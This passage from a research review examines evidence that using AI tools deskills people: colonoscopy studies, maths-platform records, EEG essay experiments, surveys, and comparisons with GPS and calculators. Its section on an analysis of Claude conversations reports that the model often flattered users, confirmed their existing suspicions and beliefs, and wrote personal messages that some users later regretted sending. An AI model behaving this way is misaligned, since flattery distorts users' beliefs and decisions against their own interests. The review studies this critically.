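Researchers also have less control over who uses a model. In a laboratory, they can usually keep models away from the control group. In a three-month field experiment, control participants may use one at home or on another project, while some people in the model group may hardly use theirs. For example, if regular use lowers unaided scores by 0.30 standard deviations, and 80% of the model group and 40% of the control group use a model regularly, the groups will differ by only 0.12 standard deviations on average.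 Researchers would need about six times as many people to detect that difference as reliably as one of 0.30. The support study largely avoided this problem because its data predate ChatGPT. A company repeating it now would find it much harder to recruit agents who had never used a model.

The four main studies also cover narrow settings: maths in one Turkish school, physics on one university course, patent law, and support chats at one company. Support agents see the same questions repeatedly and can reuse good answers, so they may retain more than people doing maths or law. Because the studies differ in almost every respect, differences in their results could come from the type of work, the tool, the people's experience or the length of use.

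Larger workplace trials exist, but they often measure something other than unaided performance. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers in several industries for six months and examined how their work patterns changed. Half of them received an AI tool in the applications they already used for email, documents and meetings. Trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have examined how quickly software developers work when they may use AI. If a trial as large as the 2025 one ended with an unaided test of 1,000 people from each group, it could estimate the difference between the groups to within about 0.09 standard deviations. That is precise enough to detect a loss as small as the 0.20 in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment.

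## Observation without random assignment: clinics, usage records and surveys

Researchers can also study people who already use AI, without deciding who gets it. These observational studies can follow ordinary use for years and cover far more people than an experiment could. But people who use AI may have differed from other people beforehand, and other things may have changed around the time AI arrived. The strength of an observational study therefore depends on how well it rules out these other explanations for its results.

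### Finding polyps without AI

Some of the most direct evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They used an AI tool that analysed the camera's picture and marked possible polyps on the screen, not a language model.

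The centres introduced the tool in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned to these periods, so this comparison was not a randomised test of deskilling. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

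The mix of patients may have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

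Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, and age could explain only a small part of it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to produce a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age dropped only from 62 to 59. Other differences are harder to rule out, partly because the reason for the examination was missing for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second.

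Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the Science Media Centre (2025) that a heavier workload might have lowered detection. The workload figures probably overstate the increase, because they leave out the screening examinations that the centres stopped doing.

Luck may also have contributed to the fall. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the overall fall. A group whose rate is unusually high partly through luck tends to have a more ordinary rate next time, which is known as regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two centres where detection fell most.

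When the tool was on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced, though chance could explain that difference. The data are consistent with deskilling, in which case the endoscopists lost at least as much as the tool added, and patients gained nothing from it even when it was on. The data are also consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, in which case the tool may have helped a little.

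Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling could also explain part of the benefit measured in earlier trials. AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials, but doctors in the comparison groups may have done worse because they were working without a tool they had got used to. It is also unclear whether patients in Poland were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), but such adenomas are rare, and the plausible range for the change includes a fall of about half.

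In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, they argue, endoscopists may watch each frame less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this would be harmful only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong, so they recommend regular practice without it. The study did not measure whether endoscopists improved at anything else, so it can't test this idea. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that AI may have more effect on the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that were not counted in the study. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials are now needed to establish whether the effect is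 real.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for deskilling in Norway and did not find it. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a similar AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

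| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists clearly benefited from the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group was reliably better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced group, the plausible range for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31%.

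Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on a tool that hadn't helped them. Some had found its sound signal disturbing.

The result for the less experienced group is weaker evidence. Its examinations in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first. Doctors who have done only a few hundred colonoscopies might improve a lot in that time, which could hide a loss from using AI. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

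### Maths practice after ChatGPT

Maier and colleagues cite a much larger study, in which students seemed to retain less as they shifted work to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show whether a student used a chatbot, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require the student to read and adjust an interactive graph. If students had become faster or less interested in maths for reasons unrelated to AI, the time they spent on both types should have changed similarly.

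In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over eleven quarters, the fall reached 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten years old and probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

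The researchers then examined a placement test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which maths course a student can take. Students who took it without supervision also got faster on word problems relative to graph problems, by 11.6%, but supervised students did not. This is good evidence that the unsupervised students were faster because they used outside help, since students who had become more efficient should also have been faster under supervision.

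To measure learning, the researchers used questions that the test had added at random, which students typically answered after practising on the platform. In supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% over the eleven quarters. A drop of that size would take a student from a 70% chance of a correct answer to a 64% chance. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the plausible range runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 70% to about 81%.

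Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use readily explains why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. This is persuasive for the rise, because unsupervised students could ask a chatbot during the test. But the fall could have a separate cause, such as a decline in school leavers' reading, perhaps because of the pandemic. Supervised students would then do worse on word problems than on graph problems, while unsupervised students could compensate with a chatbot. The scores would move in opposite directions even if practising with AI had done no harm. Before ChatGPT's release, supervised scores on the two types of problem moved roughly in parallel, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but those data begin only in late 2020.

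The practice times and test scores also came from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a different sign that AI was doing students' work, a larger rise in grades in courses that rely on essays and take-home problems. In records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025, they found only small effects on grades, and these effects depended on how they accounted for the pandemic. Less-prepared students were not detectably more affected than others. This doesn't contradict the ALEKS results, because a course grade can combine assisted homework with unaided exams, and a student who did better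 on the homework but worse on the exams might end up with the same grade. Teachers may also have changed how they mark or what they set.

### What conversations reveal

Unlike the ALEKS data, records of conversations include what people asked a model and how they responded. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's records of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to study how often using Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They call these outcomes "situational disempowerment".

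A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so one study of conversations with language models mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. It compared this with a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. A severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

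In conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, the usual problem was flattery. Users sought confirmation of something they already suspected, Claude gave it, and they built further claims on it. Claude seldom invented false information. When users left personal decisions to Claude, it often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users accepted with replies such as "perfect". Some users objected to this advice, but hardly any objected to Claude's moral verdicts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher share of positive ratings than average, much as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred approving responses.

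Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, people had done something that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

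Some errors could make the estimates too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but there were only four levels, so a mild case rated as moderate would still count as agreement. Mistakes also distort estimates more when events are rare. If the true rate of severe cases were 0.05% and the model wrongly flagged 0.03% of all other conversations, the estimated rate would be about 0.08%.

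A conversation shows only part of what a person thinks and does. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend's text is manipulative, Claude tells her it is, and she replies, "you're right". The record shows that she accepted the answer, but not whether she had already made up her mind, asked a friend afterward, or still agreed the next morning. Similarly, someone who believes the government is following them may have believed it before opening the chat. To estimate how much Claude changed people's beliefs, researchers would need to know what similar people came to believe without using it.

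The researchers analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't follow someone who asked for more and more help over several months. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed over that period. The study also provides little evidence about skills, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude any loss of skill that leaves people able to see the world accurately and act on their values, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars when one has GPS. A student who copied every answer from Claude might not count as disempowered.

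### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sometimes an outside event creates a natural experiment by changing who can use a model for reasons unrelated to the users. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. Programmers elsewhere in Europe still had access and could serve as a comparison group. Much of their work is visible on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

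Three analyses of the ban reached different conclusions. The 2023 paper followed more than 8,000 professional GitHub users and found that Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though there were small falls in routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the two business days after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%.

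These results show how much conclusions about the same event can depend on which programmers researchers include and what they count as output. Many Italians may also have bypassed the ban, which, as *Beyond Code* explains, would make the estimated effect too small.

Even a precise estimate would mostly measure how useful ChatGPT was, not whether programmers had lost skill. If their output had fallen below its level from before ChatGPT existed, the cause could have been lost skill or a week spent looking for another chatbot. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began, so programmers had had little time to lose skill. The customer-support outages came after months of use, so they were a better test of retained skill.

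### What questionnaires measure

Surveys are easier to run than any of these studies, but many rely on people's own descriptions of how much they depend on AI and how well they think. A separate study described by Rismanchian and colleagues examined how 70 undergraduates did their coursework. More than half of those who clearly used AI for it denied doing so.

*Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* (Chang, 2026) shows how researchers build a questionnaire on AI use. Chang wrote 26 statements about using AI for study, asked five experts to review them, and tested them on 665 Chinese college students, who rated each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The final version has 20 statements in three groups: using AI to store or retrieve information, to help carry out tasks, and to help with judgment and decisions.

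In another sample of 1,123 students, those with higher scores also reported more dependence on AI and less monitoring of their own thinking. But students who said they used AI for judgment and decisions did not reliably report liking effortful thinking less, which is a little surprising if people hand over thinking because they dislike it. Students gave very similar answers when they took the questionnaire again (a correlation of 0.94), but their descriptions of themselves could still be inaccurate.

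Other questionnaires measure ability less directly than their labels suggest. Si, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, surveyed 353 Chinese university students about "critical thinking gains", meaning gains the students believed they had made. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, found that students who reported one standard deviation more dependence on AI scored 0.32 standard deviations lower on clinical reasoning. But the students were scored on how they said they usually think about diagnoses, not on whether they could diagnose anyone. The measure of dependence also includes feeling inefficient without AI, so a student's low confidence in her own reasoning might both raise her dependence score and lower her reasoning score.

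Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and, according to Riva and colleagues, found that frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores. The journal later corrected the paper. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This second survey measured how much critical thinking people said they did, not how well they could do it. Someone who trusts a model to tidy up an email may think less critically about it because the email doesn't need much thought.

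### Weaker reasoners may use models more

Even with a perfect test of critical thinking, a correlation like Gerlich's could arise through reverse causation, without AI harming anyone, because people who find reasoning difficult may turn to models more.

Gerlich's survey appears to add evidence of harm, because cognitive offloading statistically explained the link between AI use and lower critical thinking scores. Researchers call this mediation. They estimate how much more heavy users offload, and how much lower people who offload more score than others who use AI equally, then multiply the two. If the product is close to the whole gap in scores between heavy and light users, they conclude that the data fit a chain in which using AI leads to offloading, which weakens critical thinking.

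The same numbers can come from a chain that runs the other way. Imagine 200 people, of whom 100 are strong reasoners who score 80 on a test and 100 are weaker reasoners who score 60. Using a model has no effect on anyone's score. The weaker reasoners are more inclined to hand over mental work, so 80 of them offload a lot, compared with 20 of the strong ones. People who offload a lot naturally use models more. Whatever their reasoning ability, 80% of those who offload a lot are heavy users, compared with 20% of those who offload little. A survey would find these average scores:

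| | Heavy users of models | Light users of models |
|---|---|---|
| Offload a lot | 64 (80 people) | 64 (20 people) |
| Offload little | 76 (20 people) | 76 (80 people) |
| Everyone | 66.4 | 73.6 |

Heavy users score 7.2 points lower overall. They are also 60 percentage points more likely to offload a lot, and people who offload a lot score 12 points lower. Models did not cause any of the gap between heavy users and others, but a mediation analysis would attribute all of it to offloading, because 0.6 times 12 is 7.2. A reader might then wrongly conclude that models lowered heavy users' scores by making them offload.

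This example doesn't rule out harm to Gerlich's respondents, since a real loss could produce the same table. But the analysis assumes the direction of the chain, and data from a single moment can show only that the three measures are related, not which came first. Some evidence suggests that people do sort themselves in this way. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, those who chose not to use the model had high scores.

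Asking the questions at different times doesn't solve this problem. Wei and Wang measured dependence on AI first, critical thinking later and clinical reasoning last, which matched the order in their theory, but they measured each only once. If we asked the 200 imaginary people about their use of models in January and about offloading in February, then tested them in March, we would get the same table, because the weaker reasoners were already weaker in January.

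If researchers also tested everyone's reasoning in January, they could compare heavy and light users who started with the same score. The gap would then disappear in the imaginary group. A gap that remained in a real group would be better evidence of harm, but it could still have another cause. Learning motivation was the strongest predictor of perceived critical thinking gains in Si and colleagues' survey, and motivation can change during a course. A student who is losing interest in medicine may start asking a model for every diagnosis and also stop learning to diagnose patients herself.

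## Brain recordings and evidence from earlier tools

Most of the tests described so far measured particular skills, such as dividing fractions, finding polyps or correcting patents. A more alarming possibility is that using a model weakens something more general, such as attention, working memory or the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The evidence on this is indirect and comes from recordings of brain activity during short tasks and from research on earlier tools that also took over mental work.

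### Writing essays in an EEG cap

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of students writing essays. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, they recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. In each session, the students had 20 minutes to answer a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as its only source, another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Fifty-four students, 18 in each group, completed three sessions.

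Kosmyna and colleagues held the sessions over four months and write that ChatGPT users underperformed over that period. But the experiment involved only about an hour of writing with ChatGPT, spread over three sessions. Students in every group could presumably use it as they liked between sessions.

The students wore caps with electrodes that measure tiny voltage changes at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). From these signals, the researchers estimated connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at pairs of electrodes are statistically related. Connectivity is different from the amount of brain activity. Klein and Klein describe a reduction of up to 55% in "cortical activity" during AI-assisted writing, but the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website explains that the researchers analysed connectivity, not the strength of the brain's rhythms.

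Brain connectivity was strongest among students without tools, weaker among Google users and weakest among ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. In the first session, 15 of the 18 failed to quote a sentence from their essay correctly minutes after writing it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The simplest explanation is that they had written less of the text themselves. Someone whose friend wrote their essay would also have trouble quoting it, even if their memory had not changed.

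Only 18 of the 54 students returned for a fourth session, in which they wrote again about a topic they had already covered. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and the nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. This session was the study's only test of whether an effect outlasted the use of ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but it stayed below that of students who had worked without tools from the start. But those students had practised writing unaided in three sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study.

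Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, suggested to Scientific American another explanation, that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one. He also pointed out that connectivity rose among the students who switched to ChatGPT, though one might expect it to fall if using a chatbot simply makes the brain less engaged.

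### Problems with the analysis

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) think the study was too small for the number of comparisons it made. They calculate that researchers would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. That is stricter than the 80% many researchers aim for, which would take about 100 people by the same method. With the study's 54 people, the chance is about 50%. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance.

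The analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if the tools made no difference to connectivity, about 50 of 1,000 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how they had applied the correction.

Another problem is that the paper's count of "significant connections" doesn't measure how much the groups differed. A significant connection is a pair of electrodes whose connectivity was reliably stronger in one group than in another. If connectivity were 100 for every pair in one group and 98 in the other, precise enough measurements would give the first group all the significant connections and the second none. By this count, ChatGPT users had more connections than students without tools in the beta band, one of the faster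 brain rhythms. In some bands, ChatGPT users also had stronger connectivity than Google users, so the ranking of the three groups was less consistent than the summary suggests.

The evidence on memory also has problems. The paper's results section reports that, in the fourth session, former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than students who had switched to ChatGPT, but its discussion section reports the opposite. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting one sentence is a poor test of learning. The original researchers also asked students about their arguments, which might have shown how well they understood their essays, but did not report the answers. Google users quoted about as accurately as students without tools, so relying on an outside source did not by itself impair quoting.

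Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's weaknesses are epistemological as well as technical. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, responded to press coverage before either critique appeared. They asked journalists not to write that LLMs make people "dumb" or cause "brain damage", and said that peer review had begun. On their website, they warn readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary and describe "potential changes in learning skills", a more cautious phrase than the paper's "likely decrease".

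### Lower connectivity and lasting damage

A larger study might well confirm that connectivity is lower while people write with ChatGPT, but this would not show that ChatGPT had damaged anything. Students who get text from ChatGPT have fewer ideas to generate and fewer sentences to compose, so we should expect their brains to work differently during the task even if there is no effect afterwards. Similarly, people taking a lift have a lower heart rate than people climbing the stairs, but this doesn't show that the lift has weakened their hearts. To test for a lasting effect, researchers would have to measure everyone's connectivity while they wrote without ChatGPT, both before and after some of them had spent months using it.

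It is also unclear whether lower connectivity is worse. Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity could mean someone is more deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues suggest that differences could reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. The paper's abstract therefore treats a difference as a failure when it describes ChatGPT users as having "underperformed" at the neural level.

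Other brain studies are also hard to interpret. Klein and Klein report that when people use LLMs, theta waves at the front of the brain, a common marker of working memory load, are weaker, and a brain response linked to evaluating information is stronger. They think people may be generating less and judging more, but acknowledge that the weaker theta waves may be a sign of efficiency.

Whether brain activity is lower or higher with AI may depend on the task. *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance* describes a randomised trial in which dental students practised in virtual reality with or without support from generative AI. The researchers estimated brain activation with fNIRS, which uses light to detect changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Students with AI support had higher activation in all four regions examined. It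 isn't safe to infer harm from lower activation or benefit from higher activation without testing what people can do later.

In *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish practical use of AI from social and emotional use, and report different neural, academic and mental-health profiles for the two. Researchers can't easily attribute such differences to AI unless they also know what the users were like before they started using it.

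### Search engines, calculators, navigation and autopilots

People have handed mental work to machines for decades, so earlier tools might show what long use does. The best-known example is the "Google effect". According to Transformer, people who expect to have internet access tend to remember how to find information but not the information itself. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported the effect in 2011. In one of their experiments, people typed trivia into a computer and remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it.

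Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated a different experiment, in which hard questions supposedly made people think of search engines, and did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well, provided they had reason to trust the computer to save it. Cash and colleagues also see considerable evidence that people remember less when they can store information elsewhere while learning, partly because they put in less effort. Saving effort this way seems sensible, since effort is limited. The evidence shows that people fail to memorise particular facts, but it gives no reason to think they have become worse at memorising in general.

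The evidence on calculators is more reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hinder basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies and also found no general loss when pupils took tests without calculators. But these pupils were still being taught arithmetic, so the results mainly show that calculators do little harm when schools keep pupils practicing it, and they are weak evidence about adults who have not done long division for decades.

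Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Of the 13 drivers they retested three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. This is better evidence than a single survey, because a poor sense of direction at the start cannot easily explain a steeper decline later. But only 13 people were retested, and they chose how much to use GPS.

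Years of navigating without GPS can also change the brain. Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed trainee London taxi drivers and found that those who qualified, after three or four years of memorising the city's streets, had more grey matter in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These drivers had become better at judging distances between London landmarks, but were worse than other people at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. A visible change in the brain therefore does not necessarily mean that someone's memory has improved or declined overall.

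Cockpit automation is perhaps the closest parallel to LLMs, since pilots supervise a system that does most of the work and take over when it fails. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation was on seemed to retain these skills better. But the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

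| Tool | Common from about | Main study | Time over which researchers followed the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculators | Mid-1970s | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Mostly weeks or months |
| Computerised cockpits | 1980s | Casner and colleagues, 2014 | One assessment |
| Search engines | Late 1990s | Sparrow and colleagues, 2011 | One session |
| Satellite navigation | Mid-2000s | Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020 | Three years, for 13 people |

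Each study appeared at least a decade after the tool it examined became common, and even then most did not follow people for long. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so good evidence on its long-term effects would be surprising, and the lack of it is not a reason to think the effects are small.

### What 565 studies of digital technology add

The largest collection of evidence on earlier technologies is *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026). It covers 565 empirical papers, mostly on technologies such as smartphones, social media and television, and another 22 on AI. The reviewers deliberately looked for documented harms, so the number of papers does not measure how likely harm is. They say this approach rules out conclusions about net effects but helps to characterise the upper limit of the risk. Even the upper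 limit is doubtful, because a harm that takes thirty years to appear may not have been documented yet.

About three quarters of the studies in the main group measured people only once. All of the AI studies did so, although two also had parts lasting weeks. The AI studies also relied more on self-reports. Recent AI papers rarely cite the earlier research, so they may be repeating mistakes that other researchers have already learned to avoid.

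The main group does include longer studies, in which adolescents who often use several media at once report growing attention problems. But some studies of children suggest that those who already have attention difficulties later use screens more. Žnidarič and colleagues also find that family circumstances often explain part of these associations. When people cut down on media multitasking, their attention can improve in the short term, so at least some of the problem may be interference that stops when the interruptions stop.

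This evidence also transfers poorly to language models. A phone can harm concentration by interrupting someone who is trying to think, whereas people can hand the thinking itself to a model. Žnidarič and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier technologies mostly disrupted how people allocate their mental resources, and they hypothesize that generative AI might erode reasoning and people's ability to monitor their own thinking.

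### Whether basic abilities resist change

Cash and colleagues argue that basic abilities are resilient, based mainly on research on cognitive training, in which people practise exercises meant to strengthen working memory or attention. People usually get better at the exercises and at little else. In an extreme case that Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described in 1980, a student who practised for more than 230 hours went from repeating 7 digits to repeating 79, but could still repeat only about six letters. Cash and colleagues also cite a review which concluded that any broader gains seem to come from using mental resources more efficiently, not from having more of them.

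But the failure of training studies to raise basic abilities is weak evidence that disuse will not lower them. Those studies give a little extra mental work to people who already do a lot of it, whereas a language model could take some of that work away.

Schooling, the exception that Cash and colleagues acknowledge, is a bigger problem for their argument. They cite Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), who combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. A school year involves roughly 1,000 hours of lessons, while a training programme might last 20. If training worked at the same rate per hour as school, those 20 hours would raise IQ by 0.02 to 0.1 points, which is less than 0.01 standard deviations. No ordinary trial could detect such a small gain, so training studies would tend to find no broad improvement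 even if years of mental work did raise basic abilities.

However, IQ tests measure learned skills as well as basic abilities. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared the test scores of 1,091 Scottish people at about ages 11 and 70. More education was associated with better scores on particular tests, but the pattern did not suggest an increase in general ability. If this is right, schooling teaches many separate skills and may not be an exception.

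This would support Cash and colleagues' theory but make it less reassuring, because their distinction between skills and abilities is most reassuring when a tool takes over only one skill. Someone who uses a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and someone who follows GPS directions can still plan a budget or argue about politics. A language model can help with all of these tasks and can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. A person who stopped practising dozens of skills at once might seem less intelligent in everyday life even if their working memory were unchanged.

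People use attention and working memory all day, including when they hold a conversation, cross a road or read a model's answer. Even heavy users would still get plenty of practice, so Cash and colleagues' expectation seems reasonable for these abilities, at least in adults. Reasoning through unfamiliar problems is more at risk, because people often ask a model to do it.

Children are the most worrying case, since they may hand work to a model before they have learned to do it themselves. If doing schoolwork with a model removed a fifth of the IQ gain from each year of school, children would lose between 0.2 and 1 points a year, or 2 to 10 points over ten years if the losses added up. There is no direct evidence that this is happening, but even a 1-point loss in a year, about 0.07 standard deviations, would be too small for a one-year trial with 1,000 children in each group to detect reliably.

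## Effects on shared knowledge and the variety of ideas

The studies so far tested people working alone or with one model. But groups also benefit when their members try different approaches and share what they learn. Using a model could reduce both, even if it improved each member's own work.

Suppose ten research teams are looking for a treatment for a disease, and each has a 20% chance of finding one. If they work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one team succeeds. Now suppose all ten consult the same model, which raises each team's chance to 30% but leads them all to the same idea. Each team is now more likely to succeed, but because they succeed or fail together, the chance that patients get a treatment falls to 30%. Variety matters much less when people need a competent version of the same thing, such as a letter disputing a parking fine.

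### Better stories that are more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and ratings of usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained little.

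Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content or style get similar lists. They compared each story's list with the average list for the other stories in its group, on a scale where 100 means the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Stories scored 0.87 points higher when their writers had access to one GPT-4 idea than when they worked alone, and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five.

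These differences are larger than they look, because even unrelated stories score highly on this scale. Scores for the stories written without GPT-4 spanned only 8.1 points, so 0.87 points is about 11% of that range. It is still unclear whether a reader would notice. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model but readers have a narrower choice of stories.

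*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that the variety of ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower when people used AI, or 0.66 without one outlying result. A larger analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, described in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), covered 19 studies and found the strongest effect when people proposed solutions to a defined problem. The effect was smaller, but still detectable, in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

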